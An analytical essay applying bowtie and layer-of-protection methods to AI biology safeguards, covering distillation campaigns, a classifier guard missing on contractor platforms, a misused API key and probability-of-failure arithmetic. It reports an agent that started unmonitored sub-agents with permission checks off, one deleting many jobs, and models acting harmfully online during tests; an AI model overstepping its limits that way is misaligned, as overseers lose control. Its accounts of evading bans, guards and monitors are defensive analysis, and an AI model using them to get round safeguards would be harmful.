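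Securing a model's weights does not protect the know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale to this know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A thief with only the know-how would still have to train a model, which is beyond nearly everyone except large companies and states.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, without access to the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers often use distillation legitimately to make a smaller, cheaper model. The worry here is a rival doing it covertly and on a large scale.

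Anthropic's September threat report attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

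Blocking most of this traffic would not have been enough to stop the copying. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful copying attack, provided they produce a real improvement in the copy. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, about 1.5 million would still have got through, which is 150 times the 10,000 figure. The comparison is rough, since one transcript can contain several exchanges.

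### Whether hazardous biology carries across

No public evidence settles whether this kind of copying transfers hazardous biological ability. The Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and long agent tasks, not biology. Anthropic says its research found that a copied model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology even when the exchanges contain little about the subject. However, the threat report gives no biology results that outsiders could check.

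This is plausible because reasoning and planning are useful in every field, and the second model may already have learned a lot of biology from its own training data. Copying could make it better at using that knowledge, but exchanges about software seem less likely to supply specific facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that unrelated further training did not restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed, which suggests that copying spreads skill more easily than knowledge.

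Anthropic's defences against copying shorten or paraphrase the reasoning in transcripts of Claude's work to make the transcripts less useful for training other models. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on the transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. The defences may work badly for biology, which would suggest a higher risk, or the transcripts may offer little gain in biology to begin with, which would suggest a lower one.

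Test scores alone can't establish whether training on another model's answers improved a model's biology capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, had the best results of any open model on two of the biology tests that Reflection AI reported, and Anthropic says that Moonshot collected Claude's answers to train its models. But Anthropic does not say which Kimi models it means, and Moonshot could have reached those scores with other data. To test this properly, researchers would train two copies of the same base model, one on the collected exchanges and the other on an equal amount of ordinary text, then remove both models' refusals and compare them on biology.

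Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that a copied model is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the company that made the copy publishes the copy's weights, the copy also belongs on the bowtie's threat line for open weights.

Copying needs a separate estimate from theft because different barriers guard against it. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that appear to be part of a copying campaign and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Alibaba quickly switched to new accounts, which suggests that bans deserve little credit against a large company. As of July, the paraphrasing defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described their resistance to deliberate bypass as "not yet highly robust". These defences deserve no credit for biology until the results are clearer.

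The classifier guard deserves some credit, because a rival can't train on hazardous answers that Claude never gives. Anthropic saw this happen in cybersecurity. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

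## Finding barriers that are missing, switched off or degraded

For eleven months, tens of thousands of people could use Anthropic's models without the classifier guard, and Anthropic missed this in its February risk report. The case shows how a bowtie can include a barrier that some requests never pass through, and how to check for this.

### Eleven months without the guard

Anthropic first deployed its blocking biology classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which are used by contractors who work for outside vendors. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

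The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording which content the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, but nothing prompted anyone to read them. On the bowtie this is a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled both the blocking and the monitoring that relies on the classifiers' flags.

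Apart from the models' own refusals, that left the vendors' vetting as the main barrier. Many vendors could not have screened out even a person at the CB-1 level, with only basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone planning a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor. A job as a red-teamer, who deliberately tries to get harmful answers from a model, would have been enough.

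### What the later review found

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

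They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence that no contractor spent weeks openly asking for weapons help, but weaker evidence that no contractor sought it carefully. A red-teaming job would have been the best cover for a malicious contractor, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had come from one, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

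The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, especially among harmless-looking questions. Staff could estimate the miss rate by reading a random sample of transcripts that the model did not flag, and by planting harmful test transcripts among the real ones.

Short conversations are only partly reassuring, because the average person on the platforms had about 2,660 exchanges (133 million ÷ 50,000), which is plenty to spread a long project over many short conversations. Grouping the transcripts by person before searching them would help find such a project.

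Anthropic now says that in February its models posed a low risk, rather than a very low one, from known chemical and biological weapons. In August, it also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI systems from very low to low, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes that change to cybersecurity incidents, which are unrelated to the missing guard.

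Anthropic's reason for continued concern, "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", matters more than the revised rating. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would suspect they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. A bug bounty would not reveal such a route, because its participants attack the classifiers where they are running.

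### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms. Contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, and were misusing it. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers.

The contractors had access through a vendor's systems, not the API that customers use, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that a biological weapons project is unlikely and would worry far more that someone used the access to copy the model.

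This may be the incident described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The Next Web (2026) dates that announcement to 7 April, which would also give two weeks of access. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the company was investigating a third-party vendor environment.

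The contractors needed only one fault to get access to a powerful model without a guard. If the guard had also been running for access through the key, they would have had to get past it too. A bowtie that showed the guard on the line for staff and contractors would have listed a barrier that did not exist there.

### Checking every surface

A surface is any system through which someone can reach the model. Developers tend to think first of the surfaces customers use, so a list of surfaces should not depend on memory. Every copy of a large model needs specialised computers, so a developer can find surfaces by tracing which services send requests to those computers. This would find a contractor platform even if everyone on the safety team had forgotten it.

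The developer can then test the barriers on each surface, using an ordinary account of the kind that people there have.

| Surface | Who can reach the model | What a test should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and API | Customers | The guard blocks a standard harmful test prompt and records it |
| Other companies' cloud services | Their customers | The result is the same as on the developer's own service |
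| Trusted access | Vetted users | The relaxed guard still blocks whatever it is meant to block |
| Human feedback platforms | Vendors' contractors | The guard is on for everyone except named red-teamers |
| Internal tools | Staff, and agents that staff start | Logs exist even where the guard is off |
| Outside testers' systems | Evaluation organisations | Safeguards are reduced only for the agreed model and period |

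Anthropic already sends identical test prompts through several cloud services. If someone had also sent them from a contractor's account, they would have exposed the missing guard on the first day.

Counting blocks would have exposed it too. The guard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocks about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 blocks, or roughly 1,400 a week. Contractors' conversations differ from customers', so the actual number could have been much higher or lower, but a count of zero should have triggered an alert.

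Testing also has to check that if the model answers the test prompt, the developer can find that failure in the logs. Logging and blocking should have separate settings, so that nobody can turn off both by accident. Turning off the guard should create a record with a named owner and an expiry date. The expiry date helps prevent the kind of mistake that left Buncefield's overfill switch out of service after maintenance.

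In another of Anthropic's incidents, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since said, in its August account of its security work, that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

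A barrier can also be weak on one surface and sound on the others. After the launch of Fable 5, a bug weakened the defence that paraphrases Claude's reasoning. The bug lasted a few days and affected only one surface, so testing the defence on other surfaces would not have revealed it.

Johnson and colleagues separate a barrier's inherent strength, meaning how well it works as designed, from its condition at a particular time. Bug bounties and paid attacks measured the strength of Anthropic's guard, but not its condition on the contractor platforms. The paper suggests marking condition with colours: green for effective, yellow for partially effective, red for not effective, black for deactivated and white for no data. The guard was deactivated on those platforms, so its correct colour was black. Before anyone had tested it there, it should have been marked white, and a barrier marked white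 deserves no credit until it is tested.

### Five questions for a review meeting

Johnson and colleagues give five questions for meetings about a plant already running. The table applies them to the contractor platforms as they stood in April 2026.

| Question | Answer for the contractor platforms |
|---|---|
| Have the threats or the demands on the barriers changed? | Yes. The models are much more capable than in May 2025, and tens of thousands of contractors can talk to them |
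| What condition are the barriers in? | The guard is off, its flags are not recorded, and many vendors' checks are weak |
| Is it safe to continue, or should the operation stop? | Stop open-ended chats with any model that needs the guard, until the guard works |
| Do the barriers need immediate repair or temporary additions? | Turn on the guard, test it, and have staff read the transcripts of anyone who must work without it |
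| How should longer-term repairs be prioritised? | Separate logging from blocking first, then search for other surfaces with the same setting, then improve vendors' screening |

A company has most reason to avoid the third question, because stopping costs money and delays training. In this case the answer should have been easy, because the fault was a setting. A pause might have lasted hours or days, while continuing would have left thousands of weakly vetted people with unguarded access. Customers could have kept using the public service if test prompts confirmed that its guard was working.

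The decision would be harder if the repair took three months. The developer could then keep most of the work going temporarily by having contractors rate fixed answers, which gives them no way to ask for anything, or by moving open-ended work to a model too weak to need the guard. Asking contractors to sign a promise not to discuss biology would not be a barrier.

Red-teamers, much like users with trusted access, need separate treatment because some of them can't do their job with the guard on. The developer should vet them itself, give exemptions to named people for a limited time, and keep complete logs.

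Deciding in advance when to stop serving a model would make the decision less vulnerable to commercial pressure. For example, a surface could automatically stop serving the model if the guard misses the standard test prompt and nobody repairs it within two hours. GovAI similarly recommends tying each capability threshold to a named response. A faulty test could interrupt innocent users, so the system should repeat the test before stopping service.

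### When to redraw the diagram

A single meeting rarely has time to examine every barrier in depth. Johnson and colleagues suggest covering known problems every time and taking the other barriers in rotation, for example over 12 months. That schedule may suit a petrol tank, but a guard on an AI model that is checked only once a year could have been off for eleven months before the check.

Anthropic reviews its overall risk more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of its voluntary safety rules, promises a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy makes no similar promise for a failed safeguard. Anthropic will generally report such failures in the next risk report, which is why a gap that ended in April became public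 only in August.

The diagram needs to change when either the hazard or a barrier changes, so a new model should not be the only trigger.

| Trigger | What to check on the diagram |
|---|---|
| A new model | Whether the hazard has grown, and whether shorter conversations or agents now give enough help to matter |
| A new access route | Which threat lines it belongs to, and whether each barrier on those lines runs there |
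| A filter change | How much credit the guard still deserves, especially against harmless-looking questions |
| A jailbreak report | Whether the person went through the guard or around it, and which other surfaces have the same weakness |
| A failure at another company | Whether the same fault exists here |

Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology filter in August is an example of the third trigger. The company retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally catch harmful requests. This change requires revisiting the guard's credit on every line of the bowtie that includes Fable 5, even though there was no attack.

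The last trigger comes from a separate set of failures, in which Anthropic's models took harmful actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. A letter from a member of the US Congress (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps.

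Developers change their filters and software constantly, and redrawing the diagram each time would soon become a formality. For a small change, they need only rerun the tests on every affected surface before the change goes live, and redraw the diagram if the results differ.

### Who can check, and what they may see

A developer's own staff can see more of its barriers than anyone else. Under its July policy, Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. But the omission in February's report got through staff review, even though the reviewers had colleagues running the contractor platforms.

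AI models can now do some of this work. For the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for errors and omissions. In 24 minutes it produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. A model could similarly search the code for every setting that disables the biology guard. People would need to check the results, because the model would be reviewing claims about itself and related models.

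Outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. For its review of the section on automated research, METR received a private supplement that included an internal review of the report, some internal monitoring results and details of a staff survey. Anthropic's policy says that a full external reviewer gets the report with only legally necessary redactions, can publish criticisms, and must have no financial interest in the company. But the policy requires such a review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model able to automate AI research to a specified degree, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A review requested by the Trust may stay private. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger a review by itself. An annual outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

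Reading the full report would not have been enough in February, because the analysis omitted the contractor platforms. An evaluator needs the list of surfaces, a test account on each and permission to inspect the settings. There is a precedent in another area, where someone from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

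Regulators have legal powers, but their access is also limited. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and must update that report if something seriously undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable. The guard's absence would seem to require such an update. Since August 2026, the Act has also let the Office demand documents and evaluate models itself. GovAI nevertheless finds that the Office has limited visibility into how developers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings, and that developers have considerable discretion over what they report. It recommends set procedures for reporting incidents and regular reports on how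 well safeguards resist misuse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The definition of such an incident resembles the list in Anthropic's policy proposal, and mostly requires an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

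| Who checks | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's reviewers | Settings, transcripts and the unredacted report | They may share their colleagues' blind spots |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer shares, sometimes including redacted text | They have no general right to inspect settings or logs |
| EU AI Office | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports, and documents on demand | It has to know what to ask for |
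| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Most safeguard failures without injuries fall outside the duty to report |
| The public | Published frameworks and redacted reports | Disclosure may come months after the failure |

Neither the missing guard nor the contractors' key seems to meet California's definition, because no one was hurt and no one took any weights. By contrast, Britain requires employers to report certain dangerous occurrences, such as some pressure vessel failures, even when they injure nobody. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever a model runs without a required guard for more than a day and has no approved exemption. The rule would have to allow confidential reports, because publicly describing an open gap could help someone exploit it.

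## Deciding which barriers to credit, with numbers

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that developers depend on safeguards that there is no agreed way to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the safeguards by function but does not rank them by effectiveness. A reviewer can still judge each barrier by the process engineers' rules, and simple arithmetic shows how much evidence each judgment needs.

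### The completed left side

After Buncefield, a group of British regulators and fuel companies set strict rules for crediting barriers in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The simplest method, like the CCPS rules, gives no separate credit to a measure that is incomplete or shares a component with another barrier. A more detailed method allows credit of at most a factor of ten for a control system that shares parts with the cause of the accident, and the analyst must demonstrate enough independence.

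The table applies these rules to the seven threat lines. It also has separate rows for copying through outputs and for the threat variant that Anthropic redacted. "Credited" means a reviewer can count at least a tenfold reduction in risk (a PFD of 0.1 or lower) against the novice in the hazard's description. "Partly credited" means the reduction is smaller, works only against some people or overlaps with another barrier's. A dash means the barrier had already failed the first test.

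| Threat line | Barrier | Effective | Independent | Auditable | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Refusal training | Yes | Not from the guard | With the developer's help | Partly credited | May miss the same requests as the guard |
| Plain questions | Classifier guard | Yes | Not from refusal training | Yes | Credited | Stops most attacks that are much harder than an open request |
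| Jailbreak | Refusal training | No | – | – | None | Most jailbreaks in tests got past it |
| Jailbreak | Classifier guard | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly credited | Tenfold at most against novices, less against experts |
| Harmless-looking questions | Classifier guard | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Partly credited | Anthropic gives no miss rate for its narrower filter |
| All three lines above | Monitoring and account closure | Against slow users | No, it uses the guard's flags | Partly | Partly credited | Shares the guard's credit, and is too slow for agents |
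| All three lines above | Identity checks | No | – | – | Degradation control only | Make account closures last |
| All three lines above | Bug bounty | No | – | – | Degradation control only | Finds weaknesses in the guard |
| Abuse of trusted access | Vetting | Against false identities | Yes | Partly | Partly credited | A qualified scientist can pass, and a stolen key avoids it |
| Abuse of trusted access | Relaxed guard | Unknown | Unknown | No published tests | None yet | Nobody outside knows what it still blocks |
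| Staff or contractors | Classifier guard | Where it runs | Partly | Yes | Partly credited | Counts only on systems that pass a test |
| Staff or contractors | Vendors' screening | No | – | – | None | Many vendors could not have screened out a novice |
| Open weights | Decision not to publish | Yes | Yes | Partly | Credited before release, none after | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Open weights | Filtered training data | Against some novices | Yes | Yes | Partly credited | Someone with the right text can reverse it cheaply |
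| Open weights | Refusal training | No | – | – | None | Anyone can remove it |
| Theft of weights | Weight security | Against outsiders without state backing | Unknown | Barely, from outside | Partly credited | Anthropic's claim excludes states and insiders with access |
| Theft of weights | Takedown of a shared copy | Rarely in time | Yes | Barely | Partly credited | Might work on one website, but not after downloads |
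| Copying through outputs | Classifier guard | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly credited | A rival can't train on answers the model never gives |
| Anthropic's redacted variant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | None | Outsiders can't assess it |

These verdicts assume safeguards as well documented as Anthropic's. A developer that publishes no tests should get no credit, even if its safeguards are excellent. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of four companies, found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Google DeepMind's report at the time contained almost no information about its safeguards.

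A factor of ten is a cautious credit for a guard that withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but engineers are just as cautious about equipment they know far better. In an AIChE table, published PFDs for a pressure relief valve range from 0.1 to 0.00001, and the recommended value for a first assessment is 0.01. For an ordinary process control system, the recommended value is 0.1. A classifier guard has a much shorter record than either, and people are trying to get past it.

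Monitoring is harder to score because it depends on the guard's flags. Primatech describes two rules for when an analyst can credit only one of two dependent safeguards. The cautious rule credits the one with the higher PFD, and the other credits the one the threat reaches first. If the guard had a PFD of 0.1 and monitoring 0.5 (invented figures), the first rule would give 0.5 and the second 0.1. The second rule is reasonable where tests have confirmed that the guard is running, because the guard acts on every request and monitoring only adds to it. Where nobody has confirmed this, even 0.5 is too low, because monitoring gets no flags if the guard is missing.

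Monitoring also relies on people, so by itself it should not get a PFD below 0.1, the usual value for an operator responding to an alarm, especially since it is much harder to tell whether a virologist means harm than whether a tank is full.

The three tests can also miss weaknesses in how a barrier is secured and changed. According to Primatech, CCPS has proposed seven attributes for a protection layer, including access security (keeping people from altering or disabling the barrier without authorisation) and management of change (checking what an alteration will do before making it). Anthropic's guard could have passed the three tests on its public service and still failed on these two attributes, because a software setting meant for internal use disabled it for contractors. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model, which would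 help expose such a gap.

### How many trials a claim needs

A developer can support a claimed PFD by having testers attack the barrier many times. For example, if testers make 30 representative attempts and the barrier stops them all, the result supports a PFD of about 0.1 or better with 95% confidence, because a barrier with a true PFD of 0.1 would stop all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

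For n trials without a failure, the highest PFD that the results leave plausible is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures, the bound is 0.095 after 30 trials and 0.0099 after 300, so a claim of 0.01 needs ten times as many trials as a claim of 0.1. One failure in 30 trials raises the bound to about 0.15, and the developer would need 46 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1.

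A trial here is one person's complete attempt to get sustained actionable help, including retries and new accounts. Counting queries instead would make almost any guard look very effective. For example, in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. But one person may send hundreds of queries in a single attempt, and someone who has found a working jailbreak can reuse it.

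The 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to what a reviewer needs. About 183 people took an active part and none got answers to all ten questions, so if each person counts as one trial, the bound is about 0.016. But nine reports contained answers to more than six questions, which might already count as sustained help. If those reports came from nine different people and each counts as a failure, the bound is about 0.08. Both bounds are between 0.01 and 0.1, so they support a tenfold credit but not a hundredfold one.

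The participants were probably better at jailbreaks than most novices, which makes the test stricter. But the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for any company to sell it, and automated attacks have since outdone human testers on Anthropic's later guards. The participants also spent only about 26 hours each, while Anthropic expects a novice to need weeks or months. Even at 26 hours per trial, the 30 trials needed to support 0.1 would take about 770 hours, and the 300 needed to support 0.01 would take 7,700. A developer could afford 770 hours of testing for every important system, but 7,700 would be expensive, and the guard might change before the testers finished.

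The formula also requires trials that are independent of each other and resemble real attempts. If thirty testers copy a jailbreak from the same website, their results provide little more evidence than one tester's would. Tests in which people only type questions into a chatbot provide no evidence about an agent with biological tools. An electrical fault that damaged the Large Hadron Collider at CERN in 2008 showed how much the choice of scenario matters. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium escaped much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis, so more calculations of that smaller leak would not have prepared anyone for the one that happened.

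Attacks are not the only reason a guard fails. It can also be off, and engineers have a formula for equipment that breaks without anyone noticing. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives it as:

average PFD = rate of undetected failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If a system accidentally lost its guard once every two years (an invented rate) and staff tested it once a year, the average PFD would be 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.25. That is too high for a tenfold credit, however well the guard resists jailbreaks. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.02 and daily tests to about 0.0007. Sending a test prompt every day takes almost no effort, so this is probably the easiest credit for a developer to earn.

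### When two barriers fail together

Multiplying PFDs is valid only when barriers fail independently. Take another illustrative case, in which a guard and a monitoring system each have a PFD of 0.1, and a fifth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The shared part is 0.02, which leaves each barrier with 0.08 of its own. The chance that both fail is:

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

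Simple multiplication gives 0.01, which understates the risk by a factor of about 2.6. Roughly three-quarters of the total comes from the shared cause, so a third barrier with the same PFD and the same weakness would reduce the total only to 0.0205. Keeping two barriers but halving the shared fraction of each one's failures, to a tenth, would reduce it to 0.0181. This is a good reason to give logging and blocking separate settings before buying another classifier.

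It is hard to tell how much two barriers share, and expert guesses are unreliable because the shared fault is often one that nobody has thought of. It is better to test the system with and without the additional barrier, and credit that barrier only with the difference. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) did something similar for biology assistants built on Claude Opus, in which the company building the assistant adds a safeguard to Anthropic's own. Two configurations appeared to respond selectively to risky requests, but nearly all of that selectivity came from Anthropic's safeguards. The added safeguard changed the results by −4.3 points in one configuration and 0.0 in the other, so the measurements supported crediting only one of the two barriers that a diagram would have shown.

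An attacker can increase the overlap between barriers' failures by targeting something the barriers share. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) found that barriers for a dam's spillway gates looked separate on the diagram but relied on the same computer network, which an adversary could target. If half of each AI barrier's failures were shared under attack instead of a fifth, the chance that both fail would double to about 0.053. Failure rates from ordinary use therefore give a lower limit on the overlap.

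### When attempts move to open weights

The calculations so far cover one line at a time, but someone stopped by one company's guard can try something else. In another illustrative example, 90 of 100 attempts use hosted models behind a barrier with a PFD of 0.1, and the other ten use open weights with no barrier. If the models are equally capable, there are 9 + 10 = 19 top events.

If the developers improve their classifiers tenfold, to a PFD of 0.01, the hosted models produce 0.9 top events instead of 9, a reduction of 90%. The open models still produce 10, so the total falls by only 43%, from 19 to 10.9.

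That assumes nobody moves from a hosted model to an open one. Each person who does adds 0.99 top events, because their chance of success rises from 1% to 100%. If nine of the 90 move, the total is 19.8, slightly more than before the improvement.

The result depends heavily on how capable the open model is. In the table, a hosted model always gives sustained actionable help once its barriers fail, but an open model gives it in only some attempts.

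| Chance that an attempt with open weights gets enough help | Top events with the old classifier | With the better one, if nobody moves | Moves that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10.9 | 9 of 90 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 5.9 | 17 of 90 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2.9 | 43 of 90 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | All 90 |

Some actors have moved. The operator who served virus researchers through an unauthorised platform sent their biology questions to more permissive models, and Zhipu turned to weaker safeguards when it couldn't copy Fable's hacking skills. Both were skilled and organised, but a novice may not know that an altered open model exists or how to run it. The share who move could therefore be well below a tenth, though no public data measures it.

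The arithmetic does not justify weaker guards, because all 100 attempts would succeed if the hosted models had none. The first tenfold reduction prevents 81 top events and the second prevents at most 8.1, so the priority after the first is to put a basic guard on every capable hosted model and to restrict what developers publish. A developer can truthfully say that the better classifier cut top events on its own service by 90%, but not that it cut the world's risk by the same amount.

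### Whether the method suits an adversary

These calculations all use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which engineers devised for equipment. A level sensor breaks regardless of whether a delivery is coming, so its PFD depends on the sensor and its maintenance. But someone who wants a weapon can look for the threat line with the weakest barriers, wait until a barrier is working poorly and learn from failed attempts, so critics can reasonably object that no fixed probability describes a barrier facing such a person.

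If three lines have barriers that fail in 1%, 10% and 50% of attempts, a person who picks a line at random succeeds about 20% of the time, and one who knows which line is weakest succeeds 50% of the time. Cutting the strongest barrier's failure rate tenfold barely helps against the first person and does nothing against the second. Cutting the weakest barrier's failure rate from 50% to 10% lowers their chances to 7% and 10% respectively. An average PFD across the lines would not show the difference between these two people.

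A guard's failures are also distributed differently from a valve's. A valve with a PFD of 0.1 fails on about one demand in ten, and nobody can predict which. If only a few people know a jailbreak for a guard, the guard may fail every time for them and almost never for anyone else. If those people make a tenth of the attempts, the guard's average failure rate is also about 0.1, but each person's chance of getting past it is close to either 1 or 0.

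Chambers, who assessed fuel companies' studies for HSE, says that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems because many of their failures depend on each other. He also warns that focusing on numerical estimates of human reliability can distract engineers from looking for barriers against human errors. HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor or who has other demands on their time.

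The objection is strongest for state programmes and trained scientists, who can compare routes and wait. It is weaker for novices, because someone with basic training may try the most familiar chatbot, copy the first jailbreak they find and give up. For a large number of such people, a failure rate is a sensible description. The objection hardly applies to accidental outages, which are random faults until somebody discovers one.

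*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) combines accidents and attacks in one diagram and treats barriers against both in the same logic. It notes that a bowtie becomes quantitative only when someone adds risk estimates to it. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a version that gives each combination of causes two likelihoods, one for accidents and one for attacks. Someone reviewing an AI system should also estimate the two separately. The chance that the guard is off comes from outage records and the testing schedule, while its resistance to attack comes from adversarial trials, and a good figure for one should never offset a bad figure for the other.

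If attackers choose the weakest line, a complete diagram would help them find it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, warns that companies would need to protect some of these maps very well. Developers could publish general verdicts like those in the table above and show the detailed figures only to reviewers bound by confidentiality.

### Bounds for each kind of attacker

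The simplest reply to the objection is to estimate a separate PFD for each kind of attacker, using the worst plausible figure, and to give a barrier no credit where there is no evidence. GovAI sketches a similar approach, with "safeguard levels" for judging whether protection is adequate against different threat actors.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 attempts come from novices, 15 from trained scientists and five from states, and that the upper bounds on the chance that an attempt causes the top event are 0.1, 0.5 and 1 respectively (these figures are invented). The upper estimate is then 8 + 7.5 + 5 = 20.5 top events. Applying the novices' bound to everyone would give only 10. A guard that improves only against novices cannot bring the estimate below 12.5, the combined contribution of scientists and states.

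These bounds are a good basis for credit because they are easy to check and hard to inflate. But they don't predict which attackers will move to another line, and they become uninformative if a reviewer is so cautious that every capable attacker gets a bound of 1.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

The bowtie does not estimate how many people will attempt an attack, but experts can try to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. The first three are to choose scenarios, break each into parts such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and estimate the risk without AI. The last three are to pick test scores that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how a model with those scores would change each part, and combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

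Each expert first estimates alone, then discusses the estimates with the others and revises them. A Bayesian network then combines the estimates. It is a diagram of probabilities in which one cause can affect several events. For instance, an attacker's skill can raise the chance of success at several steps. The network handles such shared causes better than multiplying PFDs does.

Murray and colleagues' method has weaknesses that matter for this bowtie. It does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect that more people would try if success were more likely. This missing link is close to the effect that makes displacement important. They also say that the method probably underestimates rare, extreme outcomes. One model takes experts up to a month of part-time work, and the team has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. As a check,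 they secretly altered three of 12 estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could recognise altered estimates in a field with many incidents.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The central estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI substantially improves both laboratory skill and attack planning and nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave similar medians for the two cases, 0.1% and 0.6%, also with wide ranges.

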